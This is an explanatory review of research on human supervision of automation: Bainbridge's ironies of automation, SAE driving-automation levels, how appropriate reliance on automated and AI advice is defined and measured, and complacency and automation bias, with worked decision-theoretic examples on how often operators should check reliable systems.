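# Appropriate reliance, the out-of-the-loop problem, and clear transfer of control between people and automation

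## Supervising automated systems: basic terms and the argument

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals, watches an automated system do the work and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators of power stations and chemical plants, and drivers whose cars steer themselves on a motorway. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people and equipment work together) have described two problems with supervisory control. People tend to rely on the automation too much or too little, and while it works they lose track of the task and get out of practice at it. Researchers also claim that much of the harm occurs when control passes between the person and the automation, and that designers can reduce it by making these transfers clear.

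### A loop around a loop

Suppose an operator in a chemical plant has to keep the contents of a tank at 80 degrees. Working by hand, the operator reads the thermometer, judges how far to turn the steam valve, turns it, and reads the thermometer again. This cycle of perceiving, choosing, acting and perceiving the result is a control loop. With an automatic controller, a sensor supplies the reading, a program computes a valve position from the gap between the reading and 80 degrees, and a motor turns the valve. The operator now enters the target, glances at a trend line, and steps in if the temperature drifts. The controller runs the original loop, while the operator supervises it through a slower outer loop.

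*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control in the strict sense as people setting up and occasionally adjusting a computer that itself closes the loop through sensors, motors and the surrounding process. In a broader sense, the term also covers a computer that condenses data into a display, or expands a command into detailed actions, without any feedback loop of its own. The operator may be unable to tell which arrangement is in force, because everything the operator sees or does passes through the computer in both. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, who sends general directives to staff and gets summaries back. In a very simple case, an elevator operator who sees a late passenger and presses "door open" is supervising an automatic door.

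Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke the supervisor's job into five steps, which Sheridan and Hennessy lay out as a cycle:

- planning what the automation should do
- instructing the computer
- monitoring the work and making small adjustments
- intervening when the automation cannot cope
- learning from the experience, so as to plan better

The steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting repeat quickly, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning changes the plans slowly. Sheridan's later short essay, *Automation*, lists six functions because he counts diagnosing a problem separately from monitoring for one. The separation is useful because an operator may see at once that the tank is too hot without knowing why.

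The person's share of this work depends on the system. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, extreme abnormalities trigger the emergency rods and coolant automatically, and the operators then take the follow-up actions. The operators handle less threatening failures entirely themselves.

### What to automate, and who acts when

A designer can automate some parts of a loop and leave others manual. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic. For the tank, a sensor and screen automate acquisition, and a program that predicts the temperature ten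 minutes ahead automates analysis. A plant could have both and still leave a person to choose the valve setting and turn the valve.

In this framework, Parasuraman and colleagues evaluate a design mainly by its effect on the person. They consider mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what comes next), complacency (checking the automation too rarely) and loss of skill. The framework may not predict what operators do in a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by another researcher, Kaber, agree with him that models of this type may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems.

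To describe timing, which the stages leave out, the field uses two terms from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. A person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when they work on it at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, point out that one car can combine the two. For example, a driver might share control of the steering with a system that applies gentle guiding forces to the wheel, and trade control of the speed with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car in front.

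The term "shared control" has a narrower meaning than everyday usage suggests. De Winter and colleagues explain that a collision warning does not count, because the driver still decides and acts alone. The computer that stabilises certain military aircraft does not count either, because no pilot could do that task unaided.

Trading produces a *transition of control*, the period in which a task passes from person to machine, from machine to person, or between two people. A driver can start a transition by pressing a button, while emergency braking starts one without the driver requesting it.

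SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for transfers of control because the person's job changes so much between them.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises throughout and takes over the whole driving task immediately when required |
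| 3, conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task in certain conditions | May do other things, but must respond to a request to take over or to an evident failure |
| 4, high automation | Performs the whole driving task in certain conditions, including the fallback when something goes wrong | Has no duty to take over |

At Level 2, the driver also decides when to switch the system on and off, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide to the standard. Level 3 replaces the driver with what the standard calls a fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines this as a qualified person who is receptive both to requests to intervene and to obvious system failures. "DDT" stands for the dynamic driving task, roughly the moment-to-moment work of driving.

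The international version of the standard, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), describes a Level 3 feature that drives in heavy motorway traffic but leaves the fallback to the user, and a Level 4 feature that drives within a geofenced city centre and performs the fallback itself. If a Level 3 user fails to respond, the car may take a measure such as stopping in its lane.

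At Level 3, people may stop watching the road. However, *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an industry paper from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, notes that in rare cases, such as a mechanical fault, they may have to take over without any request from the system.

The levels describe the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what the parties actually do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control but is still the driver. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can pass through several levels on one trip, and the person's duties change each time. The people who wrote the standard wanted sharp boundaries between these duties. One of them dismissed the label "Level 2-Plus" in a 2021 interview with SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, and insisted that no in-between levels exist.

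ISO/SAE International lists "control" as a deprecated term, along with "autonomous" and "self-driving". But the word is unavoidable in the human-factors literature, so it helps to distinguish carrying out a task from having authority over it, meaning permission to do the task or to change who does it.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how supervising automation affects the people who do it. The five-page paper, by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

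She started with designers who think of operators as unreliable. They try to remove operators from the system, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" to which the designer may have given little thought. In practice, the operator has to check that the automation is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

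Taking over manual control requires practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few actions and the output settles smoothly, whereas novices overshoot and the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now control the process like a novice. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting the results, because a temperature swing after a valve adjustment could be caused by the fault in the plant or by the clumsy adjustment. The automation hands over control when something unusual is happening, and handling that takes more skill than average.

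Taking over also requires knowledge, and Bainbridge distinguished what an operator knows about the plant in general from what the operator knows about its current state. Operators can recall general knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they develop it only by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the first generation of automated plants was relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. Knowledge of the current state takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act quickly after an alarm does not have that time.

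Bainbridge thought that having the operator only watch, and leave the rescue to others, would also fail. She concluded from vigilance research that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

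Plants install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person can, so the operator monitoring it cannot check those decisions as they happen. The operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is hard to see what the operator would base that on.

So automation gives the operator a job that only someone in active control could do well. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She acknowledged that operators get plenty of practice in a plant where alarms go off all day. The argument is therefore strongest for automation that nearly always works.

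The paper is mostly reasoning. Bainbridge cites studies for some of the links, such as the novices' overshooting and the half-hour limit on attention, but she did not test the whole chain. Later researchers have kept returning to her argument. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) examines case studies from three domains to see where the ironies persisted. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "out-of-the-loop" phenomenon for the combination of lost awareness, over-reliance, falling vigilance and poorer performance. Others use the term more narrowly for only the result, a supervisor's reduced ability to notice that automation has failed and to take over.

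Most of Bainbridge's remedies either prepare the operator or make preparation unnecessary. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. In the tank, the valve might open wider every day to hold 80 degrees while the heating coil clogs.

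She discussed only briefly the need for clarity about who is doing what. Drawing on work by Enstrom and Rouse, she wrote that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the same problems arise as in a human team whose responsibilities are not clearly divided.

### The argument in five steps

The case for clear transfer of control gives that brief point far more weight than Bainbridge did. It runs as follows.

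1. Supervisors rely on automation too much or too little.
2. People removed from active control lose awareness and skill.
3. Much of the harm arises when control changes hands, or when it is unclear who holds it.
4. The design of transitions and of authority changes how those moments go.
5. So clear, stable transitions and unambiguous authority reduce the harm.

The first claim is hard to establish because "too much" and "too little" reliance need a standard, and the natural one is how well the person would have done alone. A study therefore has to measure how well the automation and the unaided person each perform on the same cases, and then record when people let the automation do the task or acted on its output. An accident in which someone trusted a faulty system is weak evidence on its own, because the same habit may have prevented other accidents.

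A study of lost awareness should randomly assign people to supervise the automation or do the task by hand, then expose both groups to the same failure. Loss of skill takes longer to study. De Winter and colleagues say that proving it would require a long-term study in which one group agrees to give up the automation for an extended period while another keeps using it, and they add that this is difficult to arrange.

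Accident reports are relevant to the third claim because they can show in detail how a crew or a driver lost track of who had control. They cannot establish the word "much" in that claim. That requires counts of harm during transitions and during steady operation, along with how often transitions happen and how long they last. Investigators also know the outcome, which may make confusion over control easier to find afterwards than it was to detect at the time.

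Experiments can test whether design makes a difference. Researchers can vary the warning time, the signal, the handover procedure or the rule for whether the person or the automation prevails, while holding the rest of the task constant. Speed alone is an incomplete measure, because a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still steer badly.

The conclusion needs its own evidence, ideally accident or injury rates from real operations before and after a design change, or across comparable systems that differ in that part of the design. Better handovers in a simulator would support it only if the improvement carries over to the road, the cockpit or the control room. The conclusion could also be false even if all four premises are true. For example, Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator might know that the plant is in manual control and that nobody else will act, and still make the process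 oscillate.

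## Appropriate reliance: what it means and how it is measured

Researchers roughly agree that relying on automation, by letting it do a task or acting on its output, is appropriate when the automation does better than the person would. They disagree about whether "better" refers to the result in a particular case or to what the person could have expected beforehand, and the choice affects which experiments count as evidence of misplaced reliance.

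### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They adopt a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow.

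Circumstances often keep people from relying on automation they trust. An operator may intend to use a controller, for example, but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

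Asking people how much they rely on a system is a weak substitute for watching them use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### When to rely

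The usual terms for inappropriate reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. They also used *abuse* to describe designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on human performance. Bainbridge similarly complained that operators get whatever tasks are left over.

Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of people trusting automation when they should not. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. As an example of the opposite, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefits.

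To tell misuse from reasonable use that ended badly, we need a rule. A natural one is to rely on the automation when the expected loss from relying is lower than the expected loss from doing the task yourself:

$$p_A L_A + c_A < p_H L_H + c_H$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the automation errs, $L_A$ is the loss from its error, and $c_A$ is the resources needed to use it, including the effort of supervising it. The terms on the right are the same quantities for the person.

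Suppose an automated system errs in 2% of clear cases and 40% of foggy ones, while a person errs in 8% of both. One case in ten is foggy. For simplicity, assume that all errors are equally serious and that effort doesn't matter.

| Policy | Errors in clear cases (90% of cases) | Errors in foggy cases (10% of cases) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely | 1.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Never rely | 7.2% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
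| Rely only in clear cases | 1.8% | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Relying on the automation selectively produces less than half as many errors as relying on it constantly, but the person has to recognise fog to do this. Someone who cannot see the conditions, and knows only that there is fog 10% of the time, should always rely on the automation. This holds until the chance of fog reaches about 16%, where the automation's expected error rate equals the person's 8%.

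The harm that errors do can also change the answer. If the automation's errors did twice as much harm as the person's, perhaps because nobody noticed them in time, always relying on the automation would be worse than never relying on it, but relying on it in clear cases would still be right.

This makes it hard to give a single figure for how reliable automation must be. Wickens and Dixon estimated one in a 2007 synthesis of 35 data points from 20 studies, which Schuler (2024) describes in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. They found that people with an automated aid did worse than people without one when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. This figure is an average over the tasks in those studies. In the fog example, the person is right 92% of the time, so anyone who always followed an aid with 80% reliability would do worse than they would alone.

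### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do.

*Calibration* is the match between the level of trust and the automation's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. A driver who expects the system in the fog example to err in 6% of cases is well calibrated on average.

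Good average calibration is not enough, though. If the driver also expects a 6% error rate in fog, they will rely on the system there and end up with 5.8% errors instead of 2.6%. The driver's trust lacks *specificity*. Trust has high temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including changes due to the weather or the situation. It has high functional specificity if the driver trusts different functions to different degrees, such as the speed control more than the steering.

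*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the driver does notice that fog makes a difference, but expects the system's error rate to be 5% in clear weather and 7% in fog, when the true rates are 2% and 40%. The driver rightly trusts the system less in fog, but still relies on it there because 7% is lower than their own error rate of 8%.

### False alarms and disuse

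Parasuraman and Riley write that false alarms are a common cause of disuse of automation, and that designers often trade off false alarms against missed events without considering how rare the events are.

Even a detector that catches 99% of dangerous events and gives a false alarm in only 2% of safe cases will produce mostly false alarms if just 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 1,998 false alarms in the 99,900 safe cases. Only 99 of its 2,097 alarms, or about 5%, are true.

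A less sensitive setting might catch 90% of events and give false alarms in 0.1% of safe cases. About 47% of the alarms would then be true, but the detector would miss 10 events instead of 1. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss causes and how many alarms people ignore under the original setting.

Ignoring the original alarms may or may not be disuse. There are about 21 alarms for every real event, so an operator should respond every time if 21 responses would do less harm than neglecting one event. That might be true when responding means glancing at a camera. The decision is harder when each response means evacuating a building.

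The detector is silent in 97,903 of the 100,000 cases, and only one of those silences is wrong. With this detector, a sensible operator might check every alarm and never question a silence. Because alarms and silences can deserve such different reactions, Meyer, whose work Schuler summarises, separated *compliance*, which is acting when the automation gives an alarm, from *reliance*, which is holding back when it is silent. Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than the usual sense, which covers both.

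People seem to adjust in this direction. Schuler pooled data from earlier experiments and found that people followed alarms without checking more often when a larger share of alarms were true. They also accepted silences more often when a larger share of silences were correct. The regression slopes were 0.74 for alarms and 0.89 for silences.

It is less clear that the two behaviours are independent. In a 2007 experiment that Schuler describes, Dixon and colleagues gave some participants an aid that missed events and others an aid that gave false alarms, each 60% reliable. The misses affected only how people responded to silence, while the false alarms affected how they responded to both alarms and silence. People with the false-alarm aid also did worse on a simultaneous tracking task than people with no aid. But in a study from around the same time, Wickens and Colcombe found that student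 pilots with a 75% reliable aid performed better when it gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each.

Some apparent distrust of alarms comes from having no way to check them. Manzey and colleagues (2014) ran four experiments, also reviewed by Schuler, with a simulated chemical plant. Participants ignored many alarms when few were true and they could not verify them. They ignored far fewer when they could check an alarm against further information, even if checking took more effort. When they had more work on a second task, they ignored alarms again.

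These experiments probably understate the problem in real control rooms, because researchers usually make dangerous events much more common than they are in practice. If 40% of cases were dangerous, about 97% of the alarms from the detector above would be true.

### Judging reliance by its outcome

In many studies of AI advice, reliance counts as appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this *outcome-graded* reliance and argues against it. Suppose a bank gets two loan applications with identical details, and an AI system predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the outcome standard, following the advice was appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

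Fok and Weld prefer a *strategy-graded* standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person went with whichever of the two, themselves or the AI, they should have expected to do better. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

The fog example shows how much the choice of standard matters. The best available policy is to rely on the automation only in clear cases. A person who does this accepts wrong output in 1.8% of all cases. They also reject all output in fog, where it would have been right 60% of the time, so they reject correct output in another 6% of all cases. By the outcome standard, 7.8% of their choices are therefore inappropriate. Someone who always relies on the automation accepts wrong output in 5.8% of cases and never rejects correct output,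 so they score better by this standard even though they make more than twice as many errors.

The strategy standard is difficult to apply because the expectation depends on what information the person had. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. A person might know only the AI's past record, or might also recognise features of the case, like a photographer who overrides automatic exposure in snow. A person might also know that the AI rarely gives a false positive, and so accept its positive answers and examine only the negative ones. An experimenter who applies this standard has to decide which of these the participants could have used, which is much harder than counting outcomes.

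The two standards differ less when people can detect the errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which do not. If all errors are random, the best policy is to follow whichever party is better on average. If some are systematic, a person may be able to judge case by case, and then it makes more sense to ask whether they caught the wrong advice.

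However, even someone who catches every error may perform badly. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with the help of an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right and accept its answer then, and otherwise they sort the image themselves. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%. Both have almost perfect reliance by the outcome standard. Fok and Weld conclude that researchers should either use the strategy standard or drop the term "appropriate reliance", and that overall performance is a better goal.

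*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses expected payoff as the standard and splits a person's shortfall into two parts. It starts from a contradiction in the literature. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too rarely. But when researchers apply the outcome standard to such experiments, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow the advice too often.

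In this framework, *reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

$R$ is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. $R^m$ is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real person did, and $B$ is the real person's payoff. $\Delta$ is the most that choosing well between the person and the AI could add over always following the better of them.

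In the fog example, $R$ is 97.4% accuracy and $\Delta$ is 3.2 percentage points. Someone who always relies on the automation has only reliance loss, because they never choose which cases to rely on it for. Another person might rely on it in 90% of cases, as the best policy does, but choose those cases without regard to fog. They would make errors in 6.0% of cases, and all of their shortfall would be discrimination loss. The first person needs to use the automation less, while the second needs to learn to recognise fog. For simplicity, this example counts reliance over all cases. Guo and colleagues count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, since agreement does not reveal whom the person followed.

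### Measures of reliance on AI advice

The simplest measures of reliance do not account for whether the AI was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *agreement fraction* as the share of a person's decisions that match the AI's, and the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The agreement fraction may be high only because the person already knew the answers.

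Schemmer and colleagues have participants answer, see the advice, and then answer again. They exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
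| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* measures how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* measures how often they keep a right first answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse. To score well on both, a person has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

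The researchers tested this on 199 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half got only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them.

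Schemmer and colleagues interpret the low first figure as serious under-reliance, but this is open to question. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers selected the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own, so a participant who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore all of it. Doing so could be appropriate by the strategy standard, although participants could not have worked this out because they did not know the AI's accuracy.

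A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows why it helps to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately. Participants received advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data, such as text and images. They saw either one combined recommendation or a separate one for each kind of data, with or without explanations. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice.

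The breakdown does not show that participants judged the advice better with explanations. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no clear difference. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If the AI is usually right, an overall score can rise simply because people follow it more often.

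Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise report that people often fail to distinguish correct from wrong AI advice, and that explanations have rarely produced the expected benefits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Methods that push people to think harder about the advice tended to help, but showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect.

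Such studies are hard to compare because they use different terms. Raees and Papangelis identify three approaches. A person who switches from a wrong answer to correct advice shows "appropriate reliance" under the first, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, so the results may not apply to trained operators.

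All of these scores also require a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may not have one. Most of the scores also require the person to answer first, which a supervisor seldom does. A plant operator does not compute a valve setting before the controller does, and someone supervising an AI agent does not do the agent's work first. Researchers can instead record how often supervisors check the automation, when they intervene, and what happens when the automation fails.

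## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

An operator who checks a reliable controller every ten minutes and never finds a fault will probably start checking it less often. Researchers call this *complacency* if the operator checks less often than a stated standard requires, and so misses failures or notices them late. Incident analysts have used a more judgmental definition. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which defines complacency as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all is well.

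### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight compared with other evidence when making decisions. A person can then fail to act because the automation gave no warning (an error of omission) or follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission).

Suppose a program warns the operator of a heated tank about overheating and recommends valve settings. The operator makes an error of omission if the tank overheats, the program gives no warning, and the operator does nothing. The operator makes an error of commission if the program's sensor breaks, the program recommends more steam, and the operator opens the valve even though a second thermometer reads 95 degrees.

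Complacency can also cause omissions. If the tank overheats, the operator may never have looked at the second thermometer, which is complacency, or may have looked at it but trusted the program, which gave no alarm, which is automation bias. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know where the operator looked. Parasuraman and Riley count both as misuse.

### The 1993 monitoring experiment

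*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency, from two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main design in detail.

In that report, 24 adults used a simple flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Automation handled the third task, watching four engine gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected this, lit a red warning light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and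 press a key. After that the gauge reset itself, without any signal that the participant had missed a failure.

For half the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. For some of them it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%), and for the rest it caught 9 (56.25%). For the other half of the participants, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected people with unchanging automation to form an early opinion of it and stop revising that opinion.

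In the first block, the two groups caught about the same share of the automation's failures. The group whose automation varied in reliability then improved, and after the fourth block it was catching more than 80%. The group whose automation had constant reliability still caught a low share. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

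Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had only the gauges to watch, and these people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So people could see the failures but missed them when two other tasks competed for their attention. Boredom alone is a poor explanation, since people with nothing else to do should have been the most bored. Even at the higher reliability, though, the automation failed twice every ten minutes, so the experiment cannot show how well someone would watch a system that fails once a year.

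The instructions may have contributed to the result by drawing participants' attention away from the gauges. According to the 1992 report, the researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, but also to catch whatever the automation missed.

A low detection rate also does less damage when the automation misses few malfunctions. At 87.5% reliability, someone who caught none of the automation's misses would let two malfunctions through per block, compared with an average of 0.9 for someone who caught 80% of them under the alternating schedule. The person and the automation together performed better when reliability varied, but the advantage was greatest after the automation had shut down.

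### Attention and expertise

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later experiments and proposed a model that explains complacency and automation bias together. In this model, characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation interact to determine how much attention someone gives to the automated task and the information behind it. Someone who gives too little attention may not look at the raw data, or may look without taking it in.

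The 1993 experiments varied whether people had other tasks to do and how consistent the automation was. There is some evidence that differences between people matter too. In a 2001 study described by Gawron, Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire meant to measure their potential for complacency, then had them do a similar set of tasks. Students who scored above the median were worse at monitoring the automation and also at tracking, which they did by hand. The questionnaire scores correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, so the questionnaire may measure general inattentiveness as much as any attitude to machines.

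Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. Practice may have so little effect, at least in the gauge task, because people never learn of the failures they miss. If a participant misses both failures in a ten-minute block, the automation appears to have worked perfectly.

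Incident reports also suggest that competing tasks reduce monitoring. According to Gawron's summary, Jones and Endsley analysed 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 and found that the most common error was a failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. These findings depend on what people chose to report and how the analysts interpreted it, so they are a rough guide at best.

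### How often should anyone check?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone who divides their attention as well as possible will still miss some, because they cannot look everywhere at once. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as writing that to call such a person complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the system's design.

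A simple model shows why it can be rational to check automation only rarely. Suppose each check costs $c$, the automation fails at an average rate $f$, and a failure does damage $d$ for every hour it goes undetected. Suppose also that checks take no time and always reveal a failure if there is one, and that failures are rare enough that two almost never occur between checks.

If the operator checks every $T$ hours, the checks cost $c/T$ per hour. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for $T/2$ hours on average and does $dT/2$ of damage. The total expected cost per hour is

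$$K(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{f d T}{2}$$

Setting the derivative, $-c/T^2 + fd/2$, to zero gives the best interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{fd}}$$

The optimal rate of checking is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so automation that fails 100 times less often should get one tenth as many checks. Each failure then goes unnoticed for ten times as long on average. The table shows this for a check that costs 1 unit and a failure that causes 200 units of damage for each hour it goes undetected.

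| | Fails once in 100 hours | Fails once in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Average time before the operator notices a failure | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Damage per failure | 100 units | 1,000 units |
| Undetected failure time in 10,000 hours | 50 hours | 5 hours |
| Total cost per hour, including checks | 2 units | 0.2 units |

The better system's total burden, counting both checks and damage, is a tenth of the old system's, but its one failure looks terrible. An investigator would find that the operator had not checked for hours and that the damage was ten times worse than in a typical failure of the old system. The operator could have avoided most of the damage by checking every hour, but this would have raised the total burden from 0.2 to about 1 unit per hour.

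The argument depends on checking having real drawbacks. Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people rated vigilance tasks, such as watching a system that rarely needs attention, as a substantial mental burden. Checking one display also means neglecting the others.

An operator is complacent only if they checked less often than they should have, given what they could have known about the failure rate and the consequences of checking or not checking. Missing a failure, even for hours, is therefore not enough to establish complacency. This test for complacency is much like the strategy standard for appropriate reliance.

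Some people would still fail this test, because it's hard to learn the failure rate of very reliable automation from experience. An operator who has seen no failures in 1,000 hours might be using a system that fails once in 10,000 hours on average, but a system that fails once in 500 hours also has about a 14% chance of running that long without a failure. If the operator in the table mistakes the worse system for the better one and checks it every ten hours, the cost rises from 2 to about 10 units per hour.

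An operator might also know the failure rate and still check too rarely, because checking takes their own effort while a failure would harm somebody else. Innes-Jones, a consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance summarises, makes a similar distinction. She suggests that investigators drop the label "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to perceive the risk, or perceived it and accepted it. Better information about failures would help in the first case but probably not in the second. Designers can also make checks easier, but the best interval between checks varies with the square root of the effort each one takes, so halving the interval means cutting that effort to a quarter.

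The gauge task doesn't fit the model's assumption that damage builds up steadily, because a participant either catches a failure within ten seconds or misses it for good. Someone who looks every ten seconds catches every failure, so looking more often gains nothing. Looking less often reduces effort and the number of failures caught in the same proportion, so the best policy is to look every ten seconds or not at all. About one look in 30 would reveal a failure with the more reliable automation, and one in 9 with the less reliable version. A participant who thought a miss was as bad as 20 wasted looks should therefore watch the less reliable automation and ignore the more reliable one.

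### Checking people against a benchmark

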